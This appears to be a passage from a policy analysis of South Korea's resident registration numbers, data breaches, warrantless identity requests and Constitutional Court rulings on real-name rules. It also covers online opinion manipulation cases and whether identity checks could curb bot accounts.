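Unlike a leaked password, an RRN leaked in 2011 could not be changed. According to HeraldK's *Court allows changes to national IDs*, people used the number to open bank accounts, buy mobile phones and shop online. Because every organisation used the same number for a person, a thief could use it to combine records from separate leaks into one profile. Websites accepted a name and matching RRN as proof of identity, so the stolen data could help impostors pass the same checks through which it had been collected.

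Five victims of the SK Communications breach asked their district offices for new resident registration numbers. The offices refused because no rule allowed the change, Lee (2015) reported in *Resident registration number change should be allowed*. The interior ministry argued that changing numbers would disrupt administration and that reforming the system could cost up to 670 billion won ($571 million).

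On 23 December 2015, the Constitutional Court ruled in the victims' favour. *The Study on Constitutional incompatibility of Resident Registration Act Article 7* explains the court's reasoning. The court accepted that the numbering system had a legitimate aim and was a suitable way to achieve it. But it found that refusing every request for a new number, whatever harm a leak might cause, restricted people's control over their personal information more than necessary, and that the public benefit did not outweigh their loss. The court left the law in force to avoid confusion and gave the National Assembly until the end of 2017 to amend it. In May 2016, the Assembly created a commission to decide on these requests.

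Few people have used the right to change their resident number. From June 2017 to August 2024, the commission received 9,318 requests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Identity Theft Leads to Changing Even ○○○○○○*. About three-quarters came from people who cited financial harm, mostly from phone scams, and 1,064 of these cited identity theft. Officials approved 1,225 changes in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Name, resident number changes to automatically apply at all financial institutions* (2026). Anyone who obtained a new number still had to visit every financial institution where they had an account, though in August 2026 a government committee said it would seek to have the institutions share such changes. The right helps people who already know that somebody has harmed them, but it does little for millions of others whose old numbers remain in circulation.

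### The breaches of 2025

In 2025, thieves took personal data from two of South Korea's phone companies and its largest online retailer, and images of identity documents from a contractor for the chat service Discord. Identity rules contributed more to the collection of the stolen records in some of these breaches than in others.

| Breach | People affected | Data taken | Did an identity rule require these records? |
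|---|---|---|---|
| SK Communications, 2011 | About 35 million | Names, RRNs, passwords, usernames and contact details | Partly, for people who posted |
| SK Telecom, 2025 | 23,244,649 | 25 types, including phone numbers, subscriber identifiers and SIM authentication keys | No for the types listed here, which the network needs in order to work |
| KT, 2025 | 16,647 | Phone numbers, subscriber identifiers and handset identifiers | No, for the same reason |
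| Coupang, 2025 | 33,222,472 members and at least 4,338,368 others | Names, email addresses, phone numbers, delivery addresses, some entrance codes and order histories | No |
| Discord contractor, 2025 | About 70,000 whose ID images were exposed | Images of identity documents | No real-name rule; users sent them to prove their age |

The SK Telecom figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW*. A SIM authentication key is a secret that proves to the network that the card is genuine, so someone who copies it may be able to impersonate the customer's phone. In August 2025, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, found that the company had neglected basic security and fined it 134.8 billion won, or about $97 million. SK Telecom sued to overturn the fine. It also offered every customer a new SIM, whereas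 people whose RRNs were stolen in 2011 could not get new ones.

The KT breach was much smaller but led directly to thefts. Some customers' homes have a femtocell, a small base station that improves the phone signal. Hackers copied the credentials of genuine KT femtocells into their own equipment and got nearby phones to connect to it. They started mobile payments using names, sexes and birth dates they already had for some customers, then intercepted the confirmation codes KT's network sent. According to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *The PIPC Sanctions KT Corporation for Data Breaches* (2026), 368 customers lost about 240 million won. The regulator found that KT had failed to control access to its network for nearly a year and fined it 54 billion won.

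The count of 16,647 covers only the femtocell attack. The regulator also found malware on 38 other KT servers but could not determine what had happened on them, because the relevant logs were missing. KT had deleted logs from ten servers during an earlier inspection. The PIPC decided to accuse the company of obstructing its investigation.

A former employee carried out the Coupang breach. He had built one of the retailer's login systems and took its signing key when he left, which let him get into customers' accounts without their passwords. The Record's *South Korea hits Coupang with record $409 million fine over data breach* reports that he opened the delivery address page about 148 million times in two months. Coupang didn't notice until a customer forwarded an extortion email. More than four million of the victims weren't members, but their details were in the database because a member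 had once sent them a parcel.

The PIPC blamed the breach on poor basic security, not a sophisticated attack. It fined Coupang 423.6 billion won for the breach and another 201.1 billion for other violations, including collecting records of users' online activity without permission. The Korea Times' *Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine* (2026) reported that the company planned to contest the decision.

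Discord disclosed its breach in October 2025. The stolen images showed passports and driving licences that people had sent to prove their age when appealing Discord's judgment that they were too young. The figure of 70,000 is Discord's own estimate, and the thieves claimed to have many more images. The Korean figures for 2025, by contrast, were established by a regulator. Discord needed to know only whether these people were old enough, but the documents also gave their names, faces and dates of birth. A credential that proved only the user's age would not have revealed those details.

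Korean law requires phone companies to check the identity of new subscribers. The Constitutional Court of Korea upheld this rule in *Case on Identity Verification of Potential Subscribers to Mobile Communications Services* (2019). The records that regulators listed as stolen from SK Telecom and KT were technical ones that any phone company would hold, but the rule can make such records more valuable to a thief. If each phone number is linked to a named person, banks and websites can accept control of the phone as proof of identity, so a thief who takes over the phone can impersonate its owner. After the breaches, the government introduced face checks for opening new phone lines.

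Supporters of a real-name rule could fairly cite Coupang as evidence that companies will lose people's names and addresses with or without one. The thief in that case could also learn what some customers had bought. A real-name system adds a further risk because it records who is behind a screen name. Someone who stole a forum's verification records could learn who had criticised an employer or described an illness under a pseudonym. The hackers who robbed SK Communications took usernames and legal names together.

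### How investigators obtain a name

Korean investigators can usually get users' identity records without a warrant. Under Article 83(3) of the Telecommunications Business Act, police, prosecutors and intelligence agencies can ask a telecommunications or internet company for a user's name, resident registration number (RRN), address, phone number and user ID, and the dates on which the user joined and left. The request must give a reason and explain the user's connection to the case. The law allows the company to comply but does not require it to.

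Phone companies answered 395,061 such requests in the first half of 2012, up from 326,785 in the first half of 2011, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013*. One request can cover many people. Government statistics that count phone numbers rather than requests show about 13 million in 2014 and about 5.5 million in 2020, in a country of some 51 million people. Some of these are repeats. Investigators often ask about everyone a suspect has called, so the figures include many people who were not suspected of anything. Most of the count concerns phone subscribers, not people who wrote online posts.

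For many years, people were not told when investigators obtained their details and could find out only by asking. In December 2021, one man asked his phone company and learned that it had given prosecutors his name, RRN and address three times that year. His complaint became part of the case the Constitutional Court decided on 21 July 2022.

### The arrest of Minerva

The best-known Korean case of the state unmasking an anonymous writer began on Agora, a discussion forum on the portal Daum. In 2008, a user called Minerva wrote long posts on the forum about the economy and became famous for predicting the collapse of the American bank Lehman Brothers. On 29 December, he wrote that the government had ordered banks and large companies to stop buying dollars, but the government denied it.

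In January 2009, prosecutors arrested Park Dae-sung, an unemployed man of about 30 with no training in economics. They charged him under a law against spreading false information with intent to harm the public interest. A Seoul court acquitted him in April, finding insufficient proof that he had known the information was false or had meant to do harm. By then he had spent more than three months in detention. The Constitutional Court struck down the offence in December 2010.

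Press reports at the time said that prosecutors had traced Park through the internet address of his posts and the registration details that Daum held. The real-name law guaranteed that Daum had a record of him, but prosecutors may not have needed the law to find him. The big portals were already collecting names and RRNs before 2007, and an internet address alone can lead investigators to the provider and then to the account holder. The case is stronger evidence of the risk to pseudonymous writers once the state can learn their names. Park was acquitted, but only after he had been arrested, and other writers could see that a mistaken post about the currency might get them arrested too.

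### The courts and warrantless requests

On 23 August 2012, the day it struck down the real-name law, the Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge to requests for subscriber data. It reasoned that companies handed over the data voluntarily, so the law permitting the requests did not directly restrict anyone's rights.

Two months later, an appeal court in Seoul took a different view of companies' duties to their users. A man had posted a video on the portal Naver that made the figure skater Kim Yuna appear to avoid a government minister's embrace. The minister complained of defamation, and Naver gave the man's details to the police at their request. The court ordered Naver's operator to pay him 500,000 won (about $450) because it had not considered whether it should comply. After the ruling, the large portals stopped answering such requests without a warrant. In 2016, the Supreme Court reversed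 the decision, holding that a company didn't have to examine the merits of each request.

In July 2022, the Constitutional Court again held that investigators needed no warrant, because companies were free to refuse their requests. It also considered the power proportionate, since the law limited requests to basic details. But investigators had no duty to tell users afterwards that their data had been obtained, and users who didn't know about a search couldn't challenge it. The court held that this lack of notice violated due process and gave the National Assembly until the end of 2023 to correct it.

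Five of the justices disagreed that the handovers were voluntary, pointing out that users had no opportunity to object to the release of their data. Another justice, Lee Jong-seok, also thought the power was excessive. He noted that people called the RRN a "master key" because it could give access to other sensitive records. He argued that a name, birth date, address and phone number would be enough to identify a suspect or a victim, and that the law set no limit on how long investigators could keep the data.

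Since 2024, investigators have had to notify people whose details they obtain, normally within 30 days, but they can postpone the notice. Journalists and opposition politicians could not protest until August 2024, when they learned that prosecutors had obtained their names and other details seven months earlier, during an investigation into alleged defamation of the president.

### Help for victims of defamation and fraud

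Supporters of traceability reply that people defamed by an anonymous writer cannot sue a screen name. Fraud victims have a similar problem, and may need the police to act before the money disappears. In its 2022 judgment, the Constitutional Court said investigators used subscriber data mainly at an early stage, to identify suspects and victims, and that requiring a warrant would slow them down. Since 2007, defamation victims have also been able to get a user's details without involving the police, by asking the body that mediates defamation disputes to order a site to disclose them for use in a lawsuit.

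This is a good argument for letting victims trace a specific person after showing that they have a case, but a weaker one for checking and recording everyone's identity in advance. Investigators can often trace a person through an internet address or payment, although this may take longer and may fail if the person has hidden the connection. The published figures count requests, not the cases in which a name led to compensation or a conviction, so they don't show how much victims would lose under a narrower system.

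Traceability is most useful against people who use their own identities, such as an angry commenter who has not thought about the consequences. A professional fraudster has a strong incentive to use someone else's. The Asia Business Daily describes a phone company employee who used a customer's driving licence to open a phone line in the customer's name, then used the line to open a bank account and borrow 1 million won. The lender's records named the customer as the borrower, and a court had to rule that the customer did not owe the money.

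## The South Korean Constitutional Court's rulings on anonymous speech

On 23 August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the general real-name law. But it has upheld identity checks on people who sign mobile phone contracts, open adult material online or post on a government message board. It also twice upheld identity checks during election campaigns before reversing its position.

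### The complaints and the regulator's defence

Three people brought the first complaint. Around New Year 2010, they tried to comment anonymously on the news sites OhmyNews and YTN and found that they had to verify their identity first. Their complaint also named YouTube's Korean site, although Google had already said it would turn off Korean comments there rather than verify users. Media Today, a news site that had just learned it was on the official list, filed its own complaint in April 2010. It argued that the checks drove commenters away and cost it revenue.

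The regulator, the KCC, defended the law mainly by arguing that readers never saw anyone's name. It added that the check applied only to people who chose to post on a board open to everyone, that doing so was hardly a private act, and that the check was meant to verify identities, not to collect personal data.

The point about names was good, because a nurse who criticised her hospital under a screen name did not have to fear that her manager would see her real name beneath the comment. The claim about data was weaker, because the government's own decree required websites to keep the verification records.

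### Anonymous to whom?

The Constitutional Court of Korea based its answer to the KCC on Article 21 of the constitution, which guarantees freedom of expression. The court held that this includes the freedom to speak anonymously or under a pseudonym, without disclosing one's identity "to anyone". Requiring users to give a website their real names therefore restricts the right, even if they post under pseudonyms and no reader sees their names.

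The court had recognised the same right in February 2010, when it upheld the election-period rule. A law may restrict anonymous speech if the restriction is proportionate, so recognising the right did not decide the case.

The justices found that the law also restricted users' control over their personal data and the websites' freedom of the press, since public debate on a news site depends on what its readers can post. They rejected the complainants' claim that the checks amounted to censorship, because officials did not read comments in advance and choose which to allow, and the duty to verify applied whatever the comment was about.

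### The four steps of the 2012 decision

The court tests a restriction in four steps. The law must have a legitimate aim, and the means must be capable of serving it. There must be no less restrictive way to achieve the aim, and the public benefit must outweigh the harm to people's rights.

The real-name law passed the first two steps easily. The court accepted that the state may try to reduce verbal abuse, defamation and illegal posts. It also accepted that writers might be more careful if they knew the site had their names, and that victims could more easily find out whom to sue. At this stage the court considered only whether identity checks could help, and it examined their actual effects later.

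The law failed at the third step. The court said investigators could already trace a writer through an internet address. An offender might avoid this by using somebody else's computer or account, but could just as well pass an identity check with somebody else's name and RRN. Websites could remove or temporarily block a harmful post, the regulator could order them to act, and victims could seek damages or a prosecution. The court added that the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan managed without compulsory checks.

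The court also objected to the law's breadth. By 2011 it covered 146 sites, including nearly every major board in the country, and a site might have to keep a commenter's records indefinitely. The court said the law put investigators' convenience first and that it "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

The alternatives on the court's list also restrict speech. A portal can block a post for 30 days before anyone decides whether the complaint against it is valid. Asia Economy's *Temporary Blocking of Portal Posts Requested for Deletion is Constitutional* reports that the court later upheld this power against a challenge by two bloggers. A portal had blocked one blogger's post about President Lee Myung-bak after a church complained. The court reasoned that he could repost the material and express himself elsewhere.

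Tracing an internet address also reveals who wrote a post, but investigators start with a post they suspect is illegal, whereas the real-name law recorded everyone's identity before anyone had done anything wrong. The court objected to this universal registration in advance. It never said that Koreans had a right to be untraceable, and its argument relied on police being able to find offenders by other means.

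At the last step, the court required clear proof of a public benefit because the law restricted speech in advance. The KCC's own research did not show a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Users could leave for foreign sites, where the law did not apply, and Korean companies had to compete with services that did not check identities. Many people were already moving to social networks, which the KCC had exempted, so the law covered a shrinking share of public discussion.

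The court weighed this doubtful benefit against the harm to ordinary users. Most people have only a vague idea of what the law forbids, so some are likely to stay silent when a site demands their name and RRN. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without an RRN could not use the usual check to post. Stored records could leak, and investigators might use them for purposes unrelated to the site's reason for collecting them.

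The court gave no measurements to support its claim that people would stay silent. Studies of the law's effect found fewer posts in the first days but no clear loss over a longer period, so the evidence of harm to free speech was nearly as weak as the evidence of any benefit. The government lost because the court placed the burden of proof on it. That burden would matter in any later case where the effects of an identity check were uncertain.

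### The election-period rule, 2010 to 2021

The 2012 decision did not affect the older rule for election campaigns, which was in a different statute. The court had upheld that rule in February 2010 and did so again in July 2015. According to Son Ji-won, a lawyer at Open Net, the court thought in 2015 that a falsehood on a news site could spread unusually fast because readers trusted the site. It also noted that the rule applied only to posts for or against a party or candidate on news sites' boards during campaigns.

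The next challenge began after a district election commission fined a small online newspaper for letting readers discuss candidates without checking the readers' names. The fines were 9.5 million won (about $8,000) for the 2016 parliamentary campaign and 10 million won for the 2017 presidential campaign. The newspaper contested them, and the court hearing its case referred the real-name rule to the Constitutional Court, which also took up complaints from voters and another news site.

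On 28 January 2021, in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, the Constitutional Court struck the rule down by six votes to three, the minimum majority needed to declare a law unconstitutional. The rule had hardly changed since 2015, and the majority cited no new research on its effects. The difference was that the majority now applied the 2012 standard and found that the state was relying on an abstract possibility that checks would reduce unlawful speech.

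The majority feared that people would censor themselves to avoid political retaliation. Sites also had to delete unverified comments, even true ones. The majority considered these limits on speech especially serious during a campaign, when political speech matters most.

The judges also considered the argument that nobody can correct a false rumour in the last days before a vote. The full judgment, *공직선거법 제82조의6 제1항 등 위헌확인 등*, blames election law for this danger because it makes campaigns too short. This reply is unconvincing because a rumour that appears on the eve of a vote can do the same damage whether the campaign lasted two weeks or two months.

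The majority's practical suggestions were stronger. Readers could report false claims to the election authorities, and sites could put warnings on anonymous boards. A site could also run one board for verified users and another for everyone else, so that readers would know which kind of post they were reading and writers who wanted more credibility could verify their identity. The majority again defended anonymous speech partly by pointing out how easily the state could identify the speaker, since election officials could already obtain, without a court's approval, the name, RRN and address of someone who had posted on a website.

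### The dissent of 2021

Justices Lee Seon-ae, Lee Jong-seok and Lee Young-jin would have kept the rule, stressing how little it covered. It applied only during campaigns, which lasted 22 days for a presidential election and 13 for other elections, and people could still write freely about the candidates on a blog or personal page. On a news site, readers saw only the verification mark, and the site could not demand an RRN.

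The dissenters also doubted that the majority's alternatives would work as well. Rival camps could use a reporting system to attack each other's supporters. A rumour on an anonymous board could spread to the rest of the internet even if the board carried a warning. Punishment after the vote could not undo the result, particularly if someone other than the winning candidate had spread the lie.

The majority and the dissenters both counted the distortion of public opinion by a small number of people among the dangers the state may try to prevent. The dissenters also predicted that verified users would be less inclined to spread large amounts of material for or against a candidate. This is the closest the court came to addressing the problem of one person posing as many. But the dissenters had no evidence for their prediction, and a mark showing that a writer has verified her name does not reveal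 how many other accounts she has.

They made a fair case that punishing someone later cannot undo the damage to an election. Their claim that the rule restricted speech only slightly is harder to accept. Open Net Korea (2021), which represented Media Today and a voter in the case, said many news sites closed their comment sections during every campaign, either on principle or because they could not afford a verification system. On those sites, the rule kept everyone from commenting, including people willing to verify their identity.

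### Public message boards, phone contracts and adult material

After the 2021 decision, one part of the 2007 law still required public bodies to verify the identity of anyone who posted on their message boards, although Open Net Korea had announced that the decision in effect ended South Korea's entire real-name system. In June 2019, a man tried to post on several of these boards, including the free discussion board of the National Human Rights Commission, and complained to the Constitutional Court when he had to prove his identity first.

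The court rejected his complaint by five votes to four on 22 December 2022, in *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions*. The majority said that people use these boards to discuss public matters and that anyone may join in, so users owe the community a greater responsibility than they would on a private site. It also said that abuse and illegal posts could make the boards less credible and disrupt the institution's work. It considered the restriction small because public bodies do not have to run message boards and citizens can address them anonymously in other ways.

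This reasoning is difficult to reconcile with the 2012 decision, because it could also have been used to defend the law that the court struck down then. In 2012, all the justices thought that deletion, damages and prosecution could achieve the law's purpose without identity checks. In 2022, the majority said such remedies could not serve the purpose as well as an advance check, according to Choi in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

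The four dissenters, Lee Seok-tae, Kim Ki-young, Moon Hyung-bae and Lee Mi-seon, kept to the earlier approach. They argued that anonymity deserves more protection on a government board than elsewhere, because it lets people without power criticise the state. They said that if an office needs to know who sent a petition or complaint, a law on petitions or complaints can require that check. Their argument seems the better one, because someone who wants to report misconduct at a district office has more reason to hide from that office than from a newspaper.

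On 26 September 2019, the Constitutional Court upheld identity checks for mobile phone contracts in *Case on Identity Verification of Potential Subscribers to Telecommunications Services*. Phone companies had refused service to two people who tried to sign up without proving who they were. The court saw the checks as a way to stop criminals from using phones registered to other people for phone scams, and to stop thieves from running up charges in a victim's name.

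The court gave weight to the timing of the check, which takes place before a new customer has called or written to anyone. It reasoned that proving her identity at that point does not reveal whom she talks to or what she says, so she has little reason to fear punishment for her words. The court also noted that companies delete the last six digits of the RRN after the check, and that customers who sign up online can use a digital certificate instead.

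Two justices dissented. They argued that anonymous communication is morally neutral and that not everyone who uses an anonymous phone intends to commit a crime. They thought the mere possibility of linking a phone's traffic to its owner was enough to discourage people from communicating. This is a serious objection to the majority's point about timing, because the link between number and name lasts as long as the customer keeps the phone.

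The court had already accepted identity checks on people seeking material unsuitable for minors. In *Identity Verification of a Person Intending to Use Materials Harmful to Juveniles*, decided on 26 March 2015, adults complained that they had to verify their identity to play certain songs and music videos. The court found the burden small compared with the benefit of protecting children. It also noted that a trusted third party carried out the check and that the rule did not itself authorise the site to keep the customer's data. The only dissenter preferred filtering software and doubted that the rule would work against foreign sites.

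### Which checks the court allows

| Decision | Identity check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Election posts on news sites | Upheld |
| August 2012 | Posts on large private sites | Struck down unanimously |
| March 2015 | Access to material harmful to minors | Upheld, one dissent |
| July 2015 | Election posts on news sites | Upheld again |
| September 2019 | Mobile phone contracts | Upheld, two dissents |
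| January 2021 | Election posts on news sites | Struck down, 6 to 3 |
| December 2022 | Posts on public bodies' message boards | Upheld, 5 to 4 |

Since 2021 these decisions have fit a pattern, though the court has never reduced them to one rule. The state may require an identity check for a particular transaction, such as buying phone service or opening an adult video, and for posting on state-run message boards, but it may not make identification a general condition of speaking on private websites, even for the few weeks of an election campaign.

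The court may move this line again. Its decision on public boards was close, and it reversed itself on the election rule within six years. The line also protects anonymous speakers less than it seems to. A Korean can comment on a news site without proving her identity to the site, but she may be writing on a phone that she could buy only after proving her identity to the phone company.

### Would the 2012 reasoning stop a law against bots?

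Demands for a new real-name law continued after 2012. In a 2019 print debate, Son Ji-won recalled that the demands had returned when small groups were accused of manipulating opinion through news comments, and again when people blamed malicious comments for an entertainer's death. Her opponent, the law professor Jeong Wan, cited an October 2019 poll in which 69.5 percent of respondents supported real names for comments and 24 percent opposed them.

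Jeong argued that a new law could avoid the faults the court had found. Sites would not have to match users against RRNs. They could encourage real names, as Facebook did, and keep a separate board for people who insisted on anonymity. He also mentioned a weaker proposal to display commenters' full user IDs and internet addresses. Son replied that the big portals already checked their members indirectly at registration and still had plenty of abuse. She added that only about 8 percent of people in a 2017 survey had posted a comment or joined an online discussion in the previous three months, so a general law would put everyone under suspicion because of a small part of that 8 percent.

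Both were writing about abusive people, and none of the court's decisions dealt with AI bots. Any prediction of how the court would judge a real-name law aimed at automated accounts is therefore an inference.

An identity-check law against bots would probably have a legitimate aim, since the court accepted in 2021 that the state may act against a few people distorting public opinion. In 2012 the court accepted that people write more carefully when they know a site has their names. That effect may extend to a bot's operator but not to the bot itself, so the law would need a new explanation of how the check helps. A check would work against bots mainly by making each account harder to get. To do that, the law would have to limit how many accounts one person can verify, which the 2007 law did not do.

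The government would have its best chance at the third step, where it lost in 2012. The court then preferred tracing and takedown, which were meant for illegal posts by people the police could find. A bot that writes 200 polite comments supporting a tax cut may not defame anyone, so there may be no victim to complain and no legal reason for a portal to remove the comments. The bot's internet address may lead to a rented server abroad. If the government could show this with real cases, the court would find it much harder to maintain its confidence in tracing and takedown.

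It would still have to show that measures without identity checks were inadequate. A site can limit how often an account posts, look for accounts that act together, offer separate boards of the kind the court suggested in 2021, or close a discussion. From 23 April 2026, Naver was to switch off comments on any news article where its AI system found too many malicious ones, according to Asia Economy's *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments*. This requires no names, but it also blocks polite commenters, and a filter for abuse may miss bots that post polite comments.

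The court seems willing to let the state place technical duties on platforms. In October 2025 it upheld the "Nth Room Prevention Act", named after chat rooms where people traded sexual exploitation videos. The law requires certain platforms to take technical and administrative measures against such material. Open Net Korea's *Regretting the Constitutional Court's Decision Upholding the "Nth Room Prevention Act"* (2026) warns that screening every video before publication amounts to prior censorship. A duty to detect bots could cause a similar dispute, but the court could consider it as an alternative to checking every user's identity.

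Most of the harms the court identified in 2012 would also occur under a law against bots, because humans would still have to prove their identity. Some people would keep quiet, some would have no suitable document, and thieves could still steal the identity records. The law would still not reach foreign sites, and a bot operator could still use someone else's identity.

The government would need new evidence of benefits, because under the 2012 standard a lack of evidence would count against the law. The KCC's research concerned defamatory and insulting posts, so it cannot show whether identity checks reduce the number of bots. To find out, the government would need to count automated accounts before and after a trial and check whether their operators had bought verified accounts.

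A narrower law would have a better chance of being upheld. It might require checks only for accounts that post unusually often or show other signs of automation, which would answer the complaint that the state was treating everyone as a suspect. It could also let users prove that they are human without identifying themselves. The court defines anonymous speech as speech without disclosing one's identity to anyone, so such a check might not restrict that right if neither the site nor the issuer of the proof could work out who had written what. It could still exclude people who couldn't get the proof, as the old law excluded foreigners without an RRN.

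## Opinion manipulation through verified accounts, and the price of an account

Researchers who studied South Korea's real-name law counted insults, mostly by ordinary commenters. Assessing identity checks as a defence against bots also requires evidence about organised operators, and two Korean criminal cases provide some. In the first, the intelligence service posted under hundreds of user names before the 2012 presidential election. In the second, a blogger used software to click on news comments through other people's accounts.

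### The intelligence service's campaign of 2012

South Korean law bars agents of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) from taking sides in politics. Under Won Sei-hoon, who led the NIS from 2009 to 2013, its psychological warfare staff praised the conservative government online and attacked the opposition. The agency's own inquiry found that 30 teams did this between 2009 and 2012, according to RT's *South Korean spy agency 'hacked' country's 2012 presidential race*. The real-name law was in force for most of that time.

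Sources differ on how many accounts the agency used. Global Voices' *Protests Erupt in South Korea Over Spy Agency's Electioneering* (2013) reported that nine agents created hundreds of user IDs and wrote more than 5,000 posts, and that Newstapa, an investigative news outlet, had linked 658 Twitter accounts to the agency. Newstapa (2023) puts the number at 660 or more, with 280,000 tweets. The first court to try Won mentioned only 175 Twitter accounts and 117 internet posts, according to The Korea Times, while the appeal court attributed 110,000 messages to his staff. The totals depended heavily on which accounts a court accepted as the agency's.

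The Twitter accounts had not gone through a Korean identity check, because the regulator had exempted social networks from the law. It is less clear how the agents got their IDs on Korean sites. The real-name law covered large forums until August 2012, so an agent who posted on one before then should have passed a check. The check would not have been much of an obstacle, since the law didn't limit accounts per person and an agent could use a borrowed name and number.

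The campaign became public around 11 December 2012, eight days before the vote, and most of the Twitter accounts disappeared almost immediately. Journalists then reconstructed part of the campaign from the tweets. Prosecutors relied on files that listed hundreds of the accounts.

Prosecutors charged Won in mid-2013. In September 2014, the first court found that agents had illegally meddled in politics but acquitted Won of breaking election law because he had not directly ordered them to get a particular candidate elected. In February 2015, the Seoul High Court found him guilty of interfering in the election and sentenced him to three years in prison (Yoo, *Former South Korean Spy Chief Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison*). The Supreme Court ordered a new trial that July, ruling that the files listing the Twitter accounts could not count as evidence (Kim, *South Korean Court Orders New Trial for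 Convicted Ex-Spy Chief*). The retrial ended in August 2017 with a four-year sentence. The Supreme Court upheld it in April 2018, with 11 of 13 justices in favor (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Lesson from the ruling*).

The 2015 setback is a fair argument for traceable accounts, because prosecutors might have depended less on a single set of files if Twitter had held a verified name for each account. But those names could have belonged to outsiders. According to Business Recorder, another court later sentenced Won to seven years on further charges, which included paying civilians to post pro-government comments. A paid civilian can honestly pass any identity check, and the record will then show a private citizen with no visible link to the agency.

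Staff of the Defense Security Command, a military agency, manipulated online opinion as well as the NIS. In January 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two aides to Lee Myung-bak, president from 2008 to 2013, for using them to do so (Financial News' *Supreme Court upholds conviction of Blue House staff* (2026)). Identity checks are a poor defence against manipulation by the state, which can also use them to identify its critics. Korean intelligence agencies can ask websites for users' names without a warrant.

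### Druking and the borrowed accounts

On Korean portals, readers could click to approve of comments on news stories, and the clicks affected the comments' ranking. Kim Dong-won, a political blogger known as Druking, manipulated these votes. His group built a program called King Crab that clicked automatically using a large stock of accounts. *Druking's opinion rigging ultimately designed to sway 2017 presidential vote* (Kim, 2018) reported a special prosecutor's finding that the group rigged comments 1,154 times in December 2016. The figure had reached 7.48 million by May 2017, when Moon Jae-in of the Democratic Party won the presidency. The prosecutor concluded that the group had been trying to help Moon's party.

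The first indictment concerned 614 user IDs and two comments on a single article. Police then found that the group had used 2,290 IDs over two days in January 2018 to make some 2.1 million clicks on about 20,000 comments, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *More manipulation by 'Druking'*. That averages 105 clicks per comment and 917 per account, or about 19 per account every hour, day and night. Baek's *A Fateful Week of 'Comment Manipulation'* reports that prosecutors eventually put the total at more than 88.4 million clicks on 1.19 million comments at Naver, Daum and Nate.

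The log-ins belonged to other people. Park (2019), in *Politics and Internet is an Inevitably Explosive Mix*, noted that none of the owners had complained, which suggests that many lent their accounts willingly. Others may not have noticed, since people have little reason to check which comments their accounts were used to approve.

These accounts had probably passed some identity check. The general real-name law had ended in 2012, but the big portals still checked their members indirectly at registration, usually through a mobile phone. An owner could pass that check and then hand over the password. The election-period rule was still in force in May 2017, but it required news sites to verify people who posted about candidates, so it did not apply to King Crab's clicks.

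A political complaint led to the program's discovery. In January 2018, comments attacking the government's plan for a joint women's ice hockey team with North Korea at the Winter Olympics gained suspiciously many approvals. The leader of the Democratic Party accused Naver of neglecting fake news, and Naver asked the police to investigate, Asia Economy reported. The police raided Druking's office and found evidence that led back to the Democratic Party, because he had worked with Kim Kyoung-soo, one of its lawmakers and an ally of Moon. By then, the program had been running for more than a year.

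The Supreme Court upheld Druking's three-year prison sentence in February 2020. On 21 July 2021, the Supreme Court of Korea (2021) upheld the conviction of Kim Kyoung-soo, by then a provincial governor, for conspiring in the rigging. The ruling made his two-year prison sentence final and removed him from office. He had denied seeing King Crab in operation, but Naver's server logs matched Druking's account of a demonstration in November 2016.

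The Supreme Court upheld Kim Kyoung-soo's acquittal on a separate election charge. Prosecutors said he had offered to get one of Druking's associates appointed consul general in Sendai, Japan, in return for help in the June 2018 local elections. The appeal court had thought such an offer was a crime only if a particular candidate already existed. The Supreme Court rejected that reading but agreed that the evidence did not connect the offer to the local elections.

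Both men were guilty of obstructing a business by interfering with its computers. In another 2021 case, the Supreme Court of Korea explained that this offence occurs only if false data or improper commands cause a system to work in a way it was not meant to. The prosecution must show a risk to the business but need not prove actual harm. The legal victim was therefore the portal, not the readers who were deceived.

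Park, a law professor who directs Open Net, thought the prosecution was unconstitutional. He argued that using another person's log-in is a form of anonymous communication, that the state may not punish speech merely for being false, and that automating one's speech is rude but should not be a crime. In his view, Druking had used software "to exaggerate the number of people that his views represent." That description is accurate, but it weakens the case for treating the clicks as anonymous speech. Unlike merely hiding one's name, clicking through 2,290 accounts gives readers a false count of supporters, and they pay attention because of that count.

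### Measures that do not require names

An account that approves 19 comments an hour for 48 hours is suspicious whoever owns it. If Naver had limited each account to 50 clicks a day, 2,290 accounts could have made 229,000 clicks in those two days, roughly a ninth of the actual number. Druking would have needed about 21,000 accounts to reach his total.

A bill introduced in South Korea's National Assembly on 26 February 2026 targets opinion manipulation from abroad. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Information and Communications Network Act* (2026), large services would have to prevent bulk posting by automated programs or through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and delete or block any such posts that got through. They would also have to show readers which country each user was connecting from and whether the user had disguised the connection.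 The services would keep automatic records of how these measures worked, which officials could inspect. The bill would take effect a year after promulgation. Digital Policy Alert lists it as under deliberation.

The ban on automated bulk activity might have caught King Crab if it covered clicks as well as posts. The country labels would have done nothing against either Korean operation, since both were domestic. An NIS agent in Seoul would have had an accurate "South Korea" label, which might even have reassured readers. The labels would also mark out ordinary people who use a VPN for privacy, and the records could become another store of user data, depending on how much detail they contain.

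Since 7 July 2026, another change to the same act has required the largest platforms to respond to false and manipulated information. The regulator designated nine platforms, including Naver, X and TikTok, according to Financial News' *KMCC to Enforce 'False Information Law' Without Grace Period* (2026). These duties concern the content of posts, so they would be hard to apply to a click or to a sincere-looking opinion from an agent.

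Naver has changed its comment sections without asking for names. In March 2026 it stopped showing comments beneath articles about politics and elections. This prevents the kind of manipulation Druking carried out there, but it also takes the comments away from polite readers. In April Naver began automatically closing abusive comment sections. That would not have stopped Druking, because he could promote comments without writing anything abusive.

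Naver's rival Daum has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 it replaced comments with a live chat that disappeared after 24 hours, but at the end of March 2026 it brought back ordinary comments, which readers can sort by number of recommendations, Asia Economy reported. Sorting by recommendations again gives an advantage to anyone who controls many accounts.

### The market in phone verification

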